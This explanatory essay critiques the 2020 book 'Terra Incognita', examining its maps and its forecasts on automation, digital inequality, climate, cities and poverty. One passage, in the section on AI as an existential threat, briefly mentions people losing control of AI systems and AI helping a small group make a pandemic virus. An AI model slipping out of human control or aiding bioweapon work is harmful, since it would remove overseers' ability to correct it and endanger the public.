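# "Terra Incognita" (2020) by Ian Goldin and Robert Muggah: its maps, forecasts and proposals on global risk

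## The book, its authors and its maps

*Terra Incognita: 100 Maps to Survive the Next 100 Years* is a book about global trends by Ian Goldin, an Oxford economist who studies globalisation, and Robert Muggah, a Canadian political scientist who works on cities, security and technology. It combines satellite maps with long chapters on how the world has changed, how Goldin and Muggah expect it to change and what people might do about it. Century, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published it in Britain in August 2020; Penguin's *Terra Incognita* (2020) lists 27 August as the audio edition's publication date. The coronavirus pandemic was then about half a year old, and both the preface and the first map are about the virus.

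The subtitle, "100 Maps to Survive the Next 100 Years", is ambitious. Maps mostly record what has already been measured, so it is reasonable to ask how much readers can learn from them about the next century.

### Goldin and Muggah

Goldin came to the subject from development finance. From 1996 to 2001 he ran the Development Bank of Southern Africa and advised President Nelson Mandela, according to his University of Oxford staff profile, *Professor Ian Goldin*. He then joined the World Bank, first as director of development policy and from 2003 as a vice president. In 2006 he became the founding director of the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary research institute. During his ten years as director, the school set up 45 research programmes and brought in more than 500 academics, according to INET Oxford's *Ian Goldin*. His own programmes there cover the future of work and technological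 and economic change. His website lists an earlier book, *The Butterfly Defect*, about how unmanaged globalisation creates systemic risk, the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads and damages the whole.

Muggah's background is in the study of violence. According to the Global Initiative Network, he was research director of the Small Arms Survey, a project in Switzerland, from 2000 to 2011, and earned his doctorate at Oxford. He later co-founded the Igarapé Institute, which works on public security and drug policy in Latin America, and the SecDev Group, a digital risk firm. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, credits him with data visualisations of homicide and the arms trade and with TED talks on fragile cities. *Terra Incognita* includes maps of homicide, small arms and "urban fragility".

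### A hundred maps in thirteen chapters

The table of contents in *Zukunft*, the German edition of Goldin and Muggah's book, lists every map by name and page number. The edition has a preface, an introduction, thirteen thematic chapters and a conclusion.

| Part of the book | Maps | Pages | One of its maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preface | 1 | 10 | The coronavirus pandemic |
| Introduction | 0 | 16 | none |
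| Globalisation | 4 | 28 | World trade |
| Climate | 8 | 50 | Sea-level rise |
| Urbanisation | 7 | 40 | Urban fragility |
| Technology | 10 | 36 | Robots taking over jobs |
| Inequality | 5 | 28 | The lights of Lagos and New York |
| Geopolitics | 8 | 36 | Nuclear stockpiles |
| Violence | 10 | 38 | The trade in small arms |
| Demography | 4 | 20 | Falling fertility |
| Migration | 9 | 34 | Refugees worldwide |
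| Food | 8 | 24 | The trade in beef |
| Health | 10 | 32 | Resistance to antibiotics |
| Education | 5 | 28 | Years of schooling |
| Culture | 9 | 28 | The spread of Netflix |
| Conclusion | 2 | 15 | Loss of biodiversity |

The climate chapter is the longest by a clear margin, though the chapters on technology, violence and health have more maps. The themes also overlap. Maps of who uses the internet appear in the chapters on technology, education and culture, and fertility appears in those on demography and health.

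The ten maps in the technology chapter give a fair idea of what seemed possible to map in 2020. Three concern renewable energy and electric cars. Others cover patents, mobile phones, internet access, the location of servers, 5G networks and Wikipedia. One is about robots taking jobs, and none has artificial intelligence in its title. This absence may reflect the format more than the authors' interests, since a world map needs figures for each country, and phones are easier to count than uses of AI.

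### EarthTime

The maps were made by the CREATE Lab, part of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The lab used EarthTime, its software for showing data over satellite images and through time. Spice (2019), in *Savvy Use of Data, Technology Tells the Planet's Story*, traces the software to the panoramas that two NASA rovers began sending from Mars in 2004, each assembled from smaller photographs. Two years later NASA, Google and the lab adapted the technique so that anyone could make such panoramas on Earth, and in 2011 the lab extended it to show change over time. The team then added Landsat satellite images going back to 1984, which let viewers watch a city grow or a forest disappear, and began to lay other data on top.

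Each figure in EarthTime has a location so the software can place it on the globe, and the team chooses how to display it, such as with dots, bubbles or colour. Adding data takes days if they suit an existing display format, but can take weeks or months if they need a new one, as with the position of every oil tanker over time. The lab accepts only public, peer-reviewed data, and by 2019 it had approached more than 800 researchers and data keepers. When EarthTime opened to the public in April 2018, it drew on more than 300 data sets from suppliers such as the World Bank, the UN Refugee Agency, NASA and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Satellite Views Show Humans Rapidly Changing the Planet* (2018). The World Economic Forum was a partner in the launch and had been using the software at its Davos meetings since 2015.

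Three of the lab's staff, Paul Dille, Gabriel O'Donnell and Ryan Hoffman, produced the maps and visualisations for the book. Carnegie Mellon University's *New UK Book Provides Perspectives For Navigating Uncertain Times* (2020) reports that dozens of them were new and that some used data released only a few months earlier. Illah Nourbakhsh, the lab's director, called it "a historical irony" that such an advanced system lends itself to a traditional hardcover. The printed maps lose EarthTime's on-screen animation through the years, because a page has room for only one or two dates.

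### What a map can support

Some of the book's maps record what was measured at a given date, such as the locations of internet servers or McDonald's branches. These maps are good evidence of who had what at that date, and they can also show who would suffer first if what they map failed. They don't show change over time; a country shown with few servers could be gaining them quickly or not at all.

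A pair of maps from two dates shows the direction and average speed of a change. *The maps that show life is slowly getting better*, Muggah's article for The Guardian based on the book, puts the share of children who die before the age of five at 1 in 11 in 1990 and around 1 in 27 in 2020. The risk therefore fell from about 9 per cent to under 4, an average fall of roughly 3 per cent a year. But the maps would look the same whether the fall was steady or most of it came early and the easy gains are over.

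If the risk of dying before age five kept falling by 3 per cent a year, it would be about 1 in 66 by 2050. This is a projection, a statement of what will happen if stated assumptions or trends hold, and the result depends on the assumed rate of decline. EarthTime also has layers of projections, some of which reach 50 or 100 years ahead, according to the National Press Foundation, which trains journalists to use the software. In one of them, the user can set global warming at 1, 1.5, 2 or 4 degrees Celsius and see how far the sea would rise. Which level of warming occurs will depend on emissions and politics, and no layer in the software can settle that. On a printed map, a projected coastline looks the same as a surveyed one, which makes the two easy to confuse.

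Judging by their titles, most of the hundred maps show present conditions or past changes. Only those on sea-level rise, robots and perhaps the effects of climate change on food show projections. Most of the book's forecasts therefore depend on the argument in the text, even where a convincing map appears beside them.

A German reader reviewing *Terra Incognita* (2020) on Goodreads noticed that its map of violence outside war zones leaves the United States white, and asked where the country's school massacres and police violence were. White might mean a low number, missing data, or a definition that excludes the country. The same reader reports that Goldin and Muggah insist maps are not neutral. Their introduction gives historical examples, which the Italian site beppegrillo.it summarises: Ptolemy's map of about 150 AD got the size and position of most countries wrong, and Mercator's 1569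 map, which served sailors well, makes Canada and Russia look much bigger than they are.

### Lagos and New York at night

Map 32, in the inequality chapter, shows the lights of Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, and of New York. It shows measured conditions and illustrates unequal access to electricity very well, but the figures later attached to the comparison are questionable. In 2021 Muggah published it with a caption that gave New York's consumption as 392 "gigawatts" a day and Nigeria's as 5, which is a ratio of 78 to 1 if taken at face value.

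A gigawatt, however, is a rate of electricity use, like a speed. The amount used in a day is measured in gigawatt-hours. New York cannot be drawing 392 gigawatts, because the whole United States averages only around 450. If the figure means 392 gigawatt-hours a day, it comes to 143,000 gigawatt-hours a year, which fits the US Energy Information Administration's figure of roughly 140,000 to 150,000 for annual electricity sales in New York State. New York City uses well under half of that.

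The Nigerian 5, by contrast, makes sense as a rate, since the national grid delivers roughly that much power in gigawatts. The ratio of 78 to 1 therefore comes from dividing an amount by a rate. Five gigawatts for 24 hours is 120 gigawatt-hours, and 392 divided by 120 is a little over 3. Figures from Nigeria's electricity regulator for those years suggest an average nearer 4 gigawatts, which would make the ratio about 4 to 1.

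The correction changes the point but does not really spoil it. New York State has about 20 million people and Nigeria had more than 200 million, so the gap per person is still roughly thirty- or fortyfold. The true gap is smaller, because many Nigerians run their own generators, which the grid figure excludes. The contrast viewers see in the image is real, but the caption compares an American state with an African country under a picture of two cities, in units that do not match. Neither the image nor the corrected sum indicates how bright Lagos will be in 2050.

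### The reviews and "informed optimism"

Professional reviewers also questioned whether maps are neutral. *Mapping our common future* (2021), a review in The Lancet, begins with diviners who looked for the future in stars and entrails, and treats mapping as a promising modern way to do the same. It calls maps "models reflecting the values of their cartographers" but finds that their simplifications "offer revelations". The Igarapé Institute, Muggah's own organisation, describes the review as positive. In *Take Out Your Map and Look* (2022), Medhora, a specialist in international development at McGill University, grants that maps present information concisely, but adds that they "project our biases" and unintentionally show what their makers do not know. His example is a Babylonian clay tablet, some 2,600 years old, with Babylon at the centre. Both reviews' reservations apply to maps in general,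 including those in this book.

The publisher's endorsements, from Steven Pinker and Martin Rees among others, are publicity and carry little weight as criticism. Readers made more specific criticisms, which concern presentation rather than the book's argument. A German reader on Goodreads rated the text above the maps, some of which were too small, blurred or badly coloured for that reader, and others complained of typing errors. *Life is Getting Better*, a post on the blog Google Maps Mania, called the maps in Muggah's Guardian article bad because of how the newspaper had presented them. The Guardian had used still screenshots of interactive maps, left in zoom buttons that did nothing, and misaligned the before and after images when it overlaid them.

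Muggah wanted those maps to support "informed optimism", the view that measured past progress shows present problems can be solved. He made the case for it in 2020 in Thrive Global's *How maps can guide us to a healthier and more sustainable future*. His main evidence is from health, where average life expectancy rose by 20 years in five decades. He attributes the long-term gains to hygiene, nutrition, antibiotics and professional medicine, along with education and simple ideas such as universal vaccination. He wants to present problems that look intractable as solvable, since "we have done this before and we can do it again", but he denies that this is a call for complacency.

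This argument is good when applied to malaria or infant deaths, because the causes and remedies are known and lagging countries can copy more successful ones. It is much weaker for new kinds of danger. Child mortality fell through many attempts in many places, and people could count the failures and learn from them. There is no such record for a danger that has never occurred, and if its first occurrence were bad enough, there would be no second attempt. Past success is therefore evidence that people are good at solving problems they can attempt repeatedly. Progress can also create new problems. Muggah lists antibiotics among the things that lengthened human life, and the health chapter includes a map of bacterial resistance to them.

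Goldin sounded less cheerful than his co-author. In StratNews Global's *Mapping the past and the present to anticipate a better future* (September 2020), he said, "We are heading for a very dangerous and less prosperous world", though he thought people could do much better if they learned their lessons. This position is more defensible than an appeal to the record because it makes the good outcome depend on what governments and citizens do next.

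## Automation, AI and the digital divide

Forecasts of how machines will affect work lack the long record that supports Muggah's optimism about health. The estimates he reports range from small effects to almost half of all jobs in the United States, and up to two thirds in some developing countries. They measure automation exposure, the share of jobs or tasks that machines could technically do, whether or not anyone will use them that way. The low and high estimates differ more in what they count than in what they assume about machines.

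### Seventy occupations and a threshold

The "almost half" figure comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). The two Oxford researchers began with a database, developed for the US Department of Labor, that describes each occupation's tasks and the abilities it needs. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each 1 or 0. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data.

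That left 632 occupations without a mark. To score them, Frey and Osborne chose nine of the database's ratings to represent things machines did badly in 2013: handling objects in awkward places, being original and dealing with people. The rating for manual dexterity runs from screwing in a light bulb to performing open-heart surgery. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and marks of the 70 marked occupations. The model then gave every occupation a number, f, and converted it into a probability with the formula P = 1/(1 + e^−f). An occupation with f = 0 has a probability of 0.5, and one with f of about 0.85 reaches 0.7, their threshold for high risk. Occupations above that threshold employed 47 per cent of American workers in 2010.

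Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on half of the marked occupations and testing its predictions on the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. This is good evidence that the marks were consistent, but it doesn't show that they were right, because the model would have learned any misjudgement the group made about what computers would be able to do. Frey and Osborne acknowledged much of this. They wrote that nobody can know whether an occupation is automatable until someone automates it, and they did not try to forecast how many people would work in each occupation. Their time horizon was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

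### American scores, Ethiopian jobs

The two-thirds figure is the World Bank's estimate for the developing world as a whole. It comes from the bank's *World Development Report 2016*, which applied the American scores to the mix of occupations in about 40 countries, most of them developing. Muggah's "up to two thirds in some developing countries" presents this overall figure as a maximum, but some countries are well above it. Silicon Republic's *Developing countries left behind by automation, research suggests* uses the bank's data to list 85 per cent for Ethiopia, 77 for China, 72 for Thailand and 69 for India.

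The same list puts the United States at 47 per cent, but that figure is not quite comparable with the bank's own. Frey and Osborne counted the share of workers in occupations that scored above a threshold, while the bank, according to the note under its chart, averaged the scores, weighted by employment. If a country had two occupations of equal size, scored 0.9 and 0.5, the first method would give 50 per cent and the second 70. A more basic problem is that most Ethiopians work on farms, and scores derived from American job descriptions are a poor guide to what a machine could do on a small plot in the highlands.

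The bank recognised that automation depends on more than technical possibility. Wages in poor countries are low, so a machine saves an employer less, and earlier technologies took longer to arrive there. The bank therefore calculated a second set of shares, which assumes that new machines will lag in each country as older ones did. It plotted these shares by country but gave no average in the text. Brookings' *Jobs and Automation*, which redraws the chart for African readers, notes that the adjusted shares are lower in most cases. Slower adoption only delays exposure to automation, but the delay gives countries time to prepare.

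### Counting people by their tasks

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, reached a much lower figure of 9 per cent of jobs, both in the United States and on average across 21 mostly rich countries. They objected that people with the same job title do different work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, yet only 24 per cent of these clerks have jobs that involve neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For shop assistants, the corresponding figures were 92 per cent and 4 per cent.

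A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of method matters. If experts rate an occupation of 100 clerks as automatable, the occupation method counts all 100 as exposed. A survey then finds that 85 of them spend much of the week calming customers, training colleagues or sorting out exceptions, while 15 do mostly routine work. The task method may count only those 15, even though the experts' view of the technology is the same. Neither figure measures job losses. If employers find machines worth buying for only five of the 15 posts, and move two of those five clerks to other duties, three people lose their jobs.

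The survey that Arntz and colleagues used asks individual workers what they do. They estimated how the American workers' answers, education and other characteristics related to Frey and Osborne's scores, then used that relationship to predict a score for each worker in each country. The 9 per cent therefore still depends on Frey and Osborne's judgement of what machines can do. Part of the drop also comes from keeping the threshold at 0.7. The new scores bunch in the middle, and a clerk who scores 0.65 is left out of the 9 per cent, though machines could perhaps do most of her work.

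| Estimate | Workers covered | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | United States, 2010 | Everyone in an occupation scored above 0.7 | 47% |
| World Bank | Developing countries | American scores, weighted by local employment | Two thirds, before adjustment |
| Arntz and colleagues | 21 OECD countries | Individuals whose own predicted score is at least 0.7 | 9%, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria |

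The task-based approach is better for estimating who might lose work, because employers buy machines to do tasks. But Arntz and colleagues treated contact with other people as a barrier to automation, which was a safer assumption in 2016 than it is now.

### The missing ladder

Goldin and Muggah's own argument about automation mostly concerns poor countries. Early in the pandemic they wrote that robotics, artificial intelligence and 3D printing, together with impatient customers and politicians who want to bring production home, remove "the comparative advantages of low-income countries".

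Japan, several other East Asian countries and then China grew richer partly by offering manufacturers cheap labour. As wages rise in one country, factories move to cheaper ones, and African countries hope to be next. Brookings' *Africa's Race Against the Machines* (2017) argues that this may not happen, because robots are getting cheaper and better, so low wages attract fewer manufacturers.

Suppose the labour for a shirt costs $4 in a rich country and $1 in a poor one, and shipping the shirt to the rich country costs another $1. Making it in the poor country is $2 cheaper. If a machine that costs the same in both places then does three quarters of the work, labour costs fall to $1 in the rich country and 25 cents in the poor one. The 75-cent difference no longer covers the shipping, so it is cheaper to make the shirt in the rich country, near the customer, even though wages have not changed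 in either country.

Goldin and Muggah thought the route out of poverty through service jobs was closing too, since computers "in the basement of a headquarters" could do call-centre and administrative work more cheaply than people far away. They expected 100 million Africans to enter the labour market within ten years. If both routes close, these young people will not have the jobs that gave earlier generations elsewhere a first step out of poverty.

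Each link in this chain is plausible, but the conclusion follows only if they all hold and their effect is strong enough to outweigh everything else that decides where factories go. The Brookings article itself attributes Africa's lack of industry more to poor infrastructure, unattractive conditions for investors and bad industrial policy than to robots.

### Objections from the record

The Center for Global Development's *Automation and AI* (2019) disputes several steps in this argument. The think tank found very few robots in developing countries outside China and attributed this to low wages. Textile work is highly routine, which should make it easy to automate, but it pays so little that robots are seldom worth their price. Few factories were moving back to their home countries, either. One consultancy counted 300 cases of production returning to the United States in 2014, when American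 multinationals had more than 25,000 foreign affiliates.

Robots in rich countries can create work in poor ones, because factories that produce more buy more parts. One study cited by the Center for Global Development found that a 10 per cent increase in the use of robots in a rich country's industry was associated with a 6.1 per cent rise in that industry's imports from less developed countries. Another found that American robots lowered the growth of Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 3.3 per cent between 2004 and 2014, while those exports roughly doubled.

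The note's evidence is mixed. It also cites work showing that rich countries with more robots had begun to import less from Latin America in the industries most open to automation, and that Chinese cities with such industries had slower growth in jobs and wages. It mentions Adidas, which closed a factory in Vietnam, cutting 1,000 jobs, and moved production to automated "speed factories" in Germany and the United States. This case was often cited as an example of automation denying poor countries the chance to develop through manufacturing. In November 2019, a few weeks after the note appeared, Adidas announced that it would close both speed factories and use their technology at suppliers in Asia.

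The think tank's evidence is good for the years up to 2019 and shows that poor countries could still develop through manufacturing then, but it cannot show that this will remain possible with later machines. The part of its case that has held up least well is its hopeful alternative, growth through services such as online freelancing, which already employed an estimated 650,000 people in Bangladesh.

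### Robots, chatbots and jobs by 2026

Manufacturers bought 166,000 industrial robots worldwide in 2011, the record that Frey and Osborne cited, and around 300,000 in 2016. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 installations in 2024, more than half of them in China. Installations have grown by about 9 or 10 per cent a year since 2011, which is fast but not explosive. This fits Goldin and Muggah's view that cheap labour is losing value, but not their view of where production would go. China is automating its existing factories as wages rise, when they might otherwise have moved to Africa. Meanwhile, Vietnam's goods exports rose from about $264 billion in 2019 to more than $400 billion in 2024, so at least one country was still developing through exports.

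Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did more to change which workers are exposed to automation. The International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025) estimated that a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to such systems, and that clerical workers are the most exposed. The share is 34 per cent in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones, whereas the World Bank's 2016 figures showed poor countries more exposed than rich ones. Both can be right, because robot arms and chatbots do different work, but using the older figures as a general guide to AI would have misled readers about which countries it would affect first.

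Employment has changed much less than exposure to automation. American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025, a period that covers roughly the first decade of Frey and Osborne's forecast. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the overall labour market in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. But in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. The two findings are compatible, since young people in a few occupations are a small part of the labour force. They also suggest that damage may first appear as jobs that employers never advertise, which a count of dismissals would miss.

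Goldin and Muggah partly foresaw which workers would be exposed. In 2020 they correctly mentioned call centres and administrative work, more than two years before most people had used a chatbot. But they treated this mainly as a threat to distant workers in poor countries, and the one map of job losses in their technology chapter is about robots. They did not single out young programmers in rich countries in their 2020 articles.

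The sources behind their figures contained better hints about which jobs AI would affect. The World Bank wrote in 2016 that the internet affects well-paid white-collar jobs even more than blue-collar ones, and that computers might soon do translation and insurance underwriting. Frey and Osborne put most office and administrative workers in their first wave of automation, and thought that software engineering might soon be largely automatable. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Their forecasts were less accurate for drivers, whom they also put in the first wave, as people still drive nearly all of America's lorries. They also thought creative work was unlikely to be automated for decades, but AI already composes songs and proves theorems.

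Goldin's statements on jobs were more cautious than the article he wrote with Muggah. STIAS's *The impact of technological change on developing countries* describes his project, dated 2020 and 2022, at an institute for advanced study in Stellenbosch, South Africa. It gives estimates of the share of jobs at risk from automation ranging from around 10 per cent to over half, states that "very little is known about the jobs of the future", and leaves open whether technology will be a springboard for Africa or widen inequality. It also states that all the estimates concern the United States and Europe, which is too strong because the World Bank has covered other countries, though it is fair to complain that the bank had to borrow American scores. In 2024 Goldin and three colleagues published *Why Is Productivity Slowing Down?*, about the weak growth of output per hour in rich countries. The paper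 is relevant to forecasts about AI, although it does not make one, because output per hour should have been speeding up if machines had been replacing workers quickly in those years.

### Phones and servers

The book's other technological theme is the digital divide, the gap between people or countries in access to or ownership of digital technology. Many people own a phone but lack internet access at home or don't use the internet. In 2016, according to the World Bank, eight in ten people in the developing world had a mobile phone, but only 28 per cent had the internet at home, against 80 per cent in advanced economies. A subsidised programme in rural Peru raised phone ownership by 12 percentage points but internet use by only 2, partly because many adults lacked the education to go online.

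Muggah, Rohozinski and Goldin argued in *The dark side of digitalization*, a 2020 article for the World Economic Forum, that success in the digital economy depends on "ownership of infrastructure, code and data", not on the number of phones. They wrote that North America, Western Europe and East Asia had well over 90 per cent of the world's data centres, while Latin America and Africa had less than 2 per cent. The United States and China accounted for more than 75 per cent of cloud computing and over 90 per cent of the market value of the largest digital platforms.

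This argument is strong on profits, since fees, advertising revenue and well-paid engineering jobs go mostly to where the owners are. It is weaker on welfare. A trader in Nairobi who takes payments by phone benefits whoever owns the servers, and the Center for Global Development credits mobile finance with transforming banking in parts of Africa. The data-centre figures support the argument only indirectly, because they show where the buildings are. An American company may own a data centre in Lagos, and a Nigerian bank can rent computing power in Ireland.

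Since 2020, AI has made infrastructure more important, as training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Code has become somewhat easier to get, because several companies, many of them Chinese, let anyone download their models. A firm in a poor country can now adapt a capable model without paying to train it, if it can get the computers and electricity to run it.

### Two doubtful numbers

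One of the companion articles forecasts 75 billion connected devices by 2022. The market research firm IoT Analytics counted about 14 billion that year, excluding phones and computers, and about 21 billion in 2025. Even with phones and computers, the 2022 total would be far below 75 billion. The article may have miscopied the date from a widely repeated 2016 forecast of 75 billion devices for 2025, but the figure is far too high for either year.

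The second number comes from the article by Muggah and colleagues, who wrote that internet services consume about a tenth of the world's electricity production. The caption under the article's main picture attributes a tenth of demand to the *growth* of those services, which is a different and even larger claim. Neither claim has a source. The world generated roughly 27,000 terawatt-hours in 2020, and a tenth of that equals a constant draw of about 300 gigawatts. Some of the largest data centres draw just over 100 megawatts, according to the article, so it would take about 3,000 of them, running day and night, to use that much.

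The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of world consumption, after several years of AI investment. The networks that carry the data use roughly as much. Including people's own phones and computers brings the total to perhaps 4 per cent. Goldin and Muggah were right that demand would grow and deserved attention, but they overstated its 2020 level by at least a factor of two.

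### AI as an existential threat

In 2021 Muggah listed AI with climate change and nuclear weapons as an existential threat, the authors' term for a danger that could end or permanently ruin human civilisation. This claim goes far beyond job losses, and the evidence on jobs cannot support it. Losing two thirds of all jobs to machines might cause misery and political upheaval, but people would still be there to respond.

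Climate change and nuclear weapons cause harm in well-known ways, including heat and blast. Other writers have proposed several ways AI could do so, such as people losing control of AI systems, or the systems helping a small group make a pandemic virus. These dangers call for different precautions, so it matters which one Muggah had in mind. The map titles in Goldin and Muggah's book do not show which, since none mentions AI. It is not established whether the book's text argues that AI could end civilisation, or by what mechanism.

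## Climate, cities, inequality and lifespan

Muggah listed both climate change and AI as existential threats, but claims about climate change are much easier to check because scientists have measured it for decades. Goldin and Muggah mapped shrinking glaciers, fires, greenhouse gas emissions and rising seas, as well as the growth of solar power and electric car sales. In 2021 Muggah added that the world was near a tipping point for climate action. His claims about cities, poverty and lifespan range from estimates of the present to hopes for 2100.

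### A month above two degrees

November 2026 was the first month on record to average more than 2 degrees Celsius above the 1850–1900 level, the usual pre-industrial baseline. The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 2.05 degrees and a previous record of 1.78, set in December 2023. A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, caused part of the jump. The Paris Agreement's limits of 1.5 and 2 degrees apply to averages over decades, so one month above 2 degrees does not breach them.

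The last 12 years were the 12 warmest on record, and the last four were the warmest of those, according to *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026), from the WMO, the UN's weather agency. Goldin and Muggah's conclusion includes a map of the warmest years, but any list published in 2020 is now missing the top four.

Forecasters disagreed about whether 2026 would be warmer than 2024, the warmest year so far. The European monitoring service Copernicus gave it about a 20 per cent chance of matching or passing 2024, as reported in Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). Hausfather's *State of the climate* (2026) averaged six data sets and put the chance of passing 2024 at 67 per cent. Both estimates came before November's record. The WMO's average for January to September was 1.47 degrees of warming, and Copernicus measured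 1.75 in October. If December is as warm as November, the average for the year will be about 1.59. Copernicus puts 2024 at 1.60 and the WMO puts it at 1.55, so whether 2026 passes 2024 may depend on the data set used.

### Has climate action tipped?

Muggah's tipping point is harder to test because it has no agreed measure. A reasonable measure would be whether emissions fall year after year without a war or recession causing the drop.

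Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), part of a yearly tally by an international group of scientists, projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 per cent, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so emissions may not have fallen at all. Oil accounts for much of the projected fall, probably because the Iran conflict disrupted supply, while emissions from coal rose. Deforestation and other changes in land use add another 5.1 billion tonnes, bringing the total to 43.3 billion, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. At that rate, the world will use up the remaining 150 billion tonnes of its allowance for limiting warming to 1.5 degrees in about three and a half years.

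The evidence on technology supports Muggah much more strongly. According to the International Energy Agency, electric cars rose from about 4 per cent of new car sales in 2020 to more than 20 per cent in 2024. The world's solar capacity more than doubled over the same period. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand. Fossil fuel use will not fall permanently until clean energy covers all of that growth, but the gap has narrowed. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 per cent in the decade before. China accounts for half of the emissions avoided through renewables and electric vehicles. Its fossil emissions are expected to fall by 0.9 per cent this year, while India's are expected to rise by 4.4 per cent.

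Muggah was therefore right about the direction of clean technology and too early about its effect on the atmosphere.

### One hundred companies

Muggah also wrote that 100 companies are behind about 70 per cent of emissions. This measurement is easy to misread. It comes from the 2017 *Carbon Majors Report* by CDP, a charity that collects environmental data from companies. The report traced 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions between 1988 and 2015 to 100 producers of coal, oil and gas. Industrial emissions exclude those from farming and deforestation. The producers include state-owned companies such as Saudi Aramco, and the report treats China's state coal producers as a single entry.

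About nine tenths of the emissions in the count come from customers burning the fuel. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which the count assigns to the company that pumped the oil, whereas a tally by consumer would assign it to the driver. Either method is legitimate, but adding the two totals together would count the same emissions twice.

The figure is useful to a government that wants to tax or limit extraction, because the government can deal with a few producers instead of billions of drivers and households. But it does not mean that 100 companies could cut emissions by 70 per cent by cleaning up their own operations. If they closed and their customers bought the same fuel elsewhere, emissions would hardly change.

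### How many people live in cities

Muggah's forecast that nearly 70 per cent of people will be urban by 2050 closely matches the 68 per cent projected in the United Nations' 2018 revision of its urban statistics. The 2025 revision seems to contradict his forecast, with one figure above it and one below. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global urban population far higher than reported, UN data show* reports that 81 per cent of people already live in cities and towns. LuminoCity3D's interactive map, *World City Populations 1975*, reports that the same revision projects only 48.3 per cent living in cities by 2050.

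The figures differ because the UN changed its definitions. Its older totals add up the populations that each government classes as urban, using thresholds that range from 200 inhabitants in Denmark to 50,000 in Japan. The new method, the Degree of Urbanisation, divides every country into one-kilometre squares and sorts settlements by density and size into cities, towns and rural areas. A city must have at least 50,000 people. UN DESA (2025), the UN department responsible, kept the national definitions alongside the new ones.

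| What counts as urban | Share of people, 2025 | Does a dense settlement of 20,000 count? |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, by the UN's uniform method | 45% | No |
| Whatever each government calls urban | 58% | In Denmark yes, in Japan generally not |
| Cities and towns, by the uniform method | 81% | Yes |

Muggah's forecast matches the national definitions, so 58 per cent is the comparable figure. The 2018 revision put 55 per cent of people in urban areas that year and projected 60 per cent by 2030, so 58 per cent in 2025 is almost exactly in line with that projection. Reaching 68 per cent by 2050 would require a rise of 0.4 percentage points a year, about the recent pace.

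Under the uniform method, the share of people in cities rose from 20 per cent in 1950 to 45 per cent in 2025, according to UN DESA's *Urbanization at a Turning Point*, and it should rise by only about 3 points more by 2050. The forecast of "nearly 70 per cent" can therefore suggest a larger migration to come than this method projects. Cities will still gain roughly a billion people because the world's population is growing.

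### Three kinds of gap

Inequality between countries is the difference in their average incomes, such as Nigeria's and Germany's. Inequality within a country is the difference in income among its residents. Extreme poverty is the number of people below a fixed income, however rich others are. One can rise while another falls, and people often mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

The Gini coefficient, which Goldin and Muggah map by country, usually measures inequality within countries. It is the average gap between any two people's incomes, divided by twice the average income. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to almost 1 (or 100 on a percentage scale), when one person has all the income.

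A map of Gini coefficients can colour a poor country and a rich one alike. In a country of two people who live on $2 and $6 a day, the average income is $4. Drawing two names at random, with repeats allowed, gives an income gap of $0 half the time and $4 the other half, so the average gap is $2. The Gini is the average gap divided by twice the average income, which is 2 divided by 8, or 0.25. If the two people had $20 and $60 a day instead, the average income would be ten times higher, but the Gini would still be 0.25.

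If the better-off person in the poor country doubles her income to $12, the country's average rises from $4 to $7 and the gap between the two countries shrinks. But inequality within the poor country grows, to a Gini of 0.36, and the person on $2 is as poor as before.

The *World Inequality Report 2022* found that over two decades income gaps narrowed between countries but widened within them. The ratio of average income in the richest tenth of countries to that in the poorest half fell from about 50 to a little under 40. Within countries, the ratio between the top tenth of people and the bottom half almost doubled, from 8.5 to 15. One person in five now lives in a country with a Gini index above 40, which the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts as high inequality.

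### The 125 million and after

Muggah said the pandemic pushed nearly 125 million people into extreme poverty. This estimate almost certainly came from the World Bank's *Updated estimates of the impact of COVID-19 on global poverty* (2021), which gave a range of 119 to 124 million. The bank had few new household surveys, so it adjusted incomes in old ones using the latest growth forecasts and compared the result with forecasts from before the pandemic. The total included about 31 million people who were already poor and would otherwise have escaped poverty, so the number of poor people rose by an estimated 88 to 93 million.

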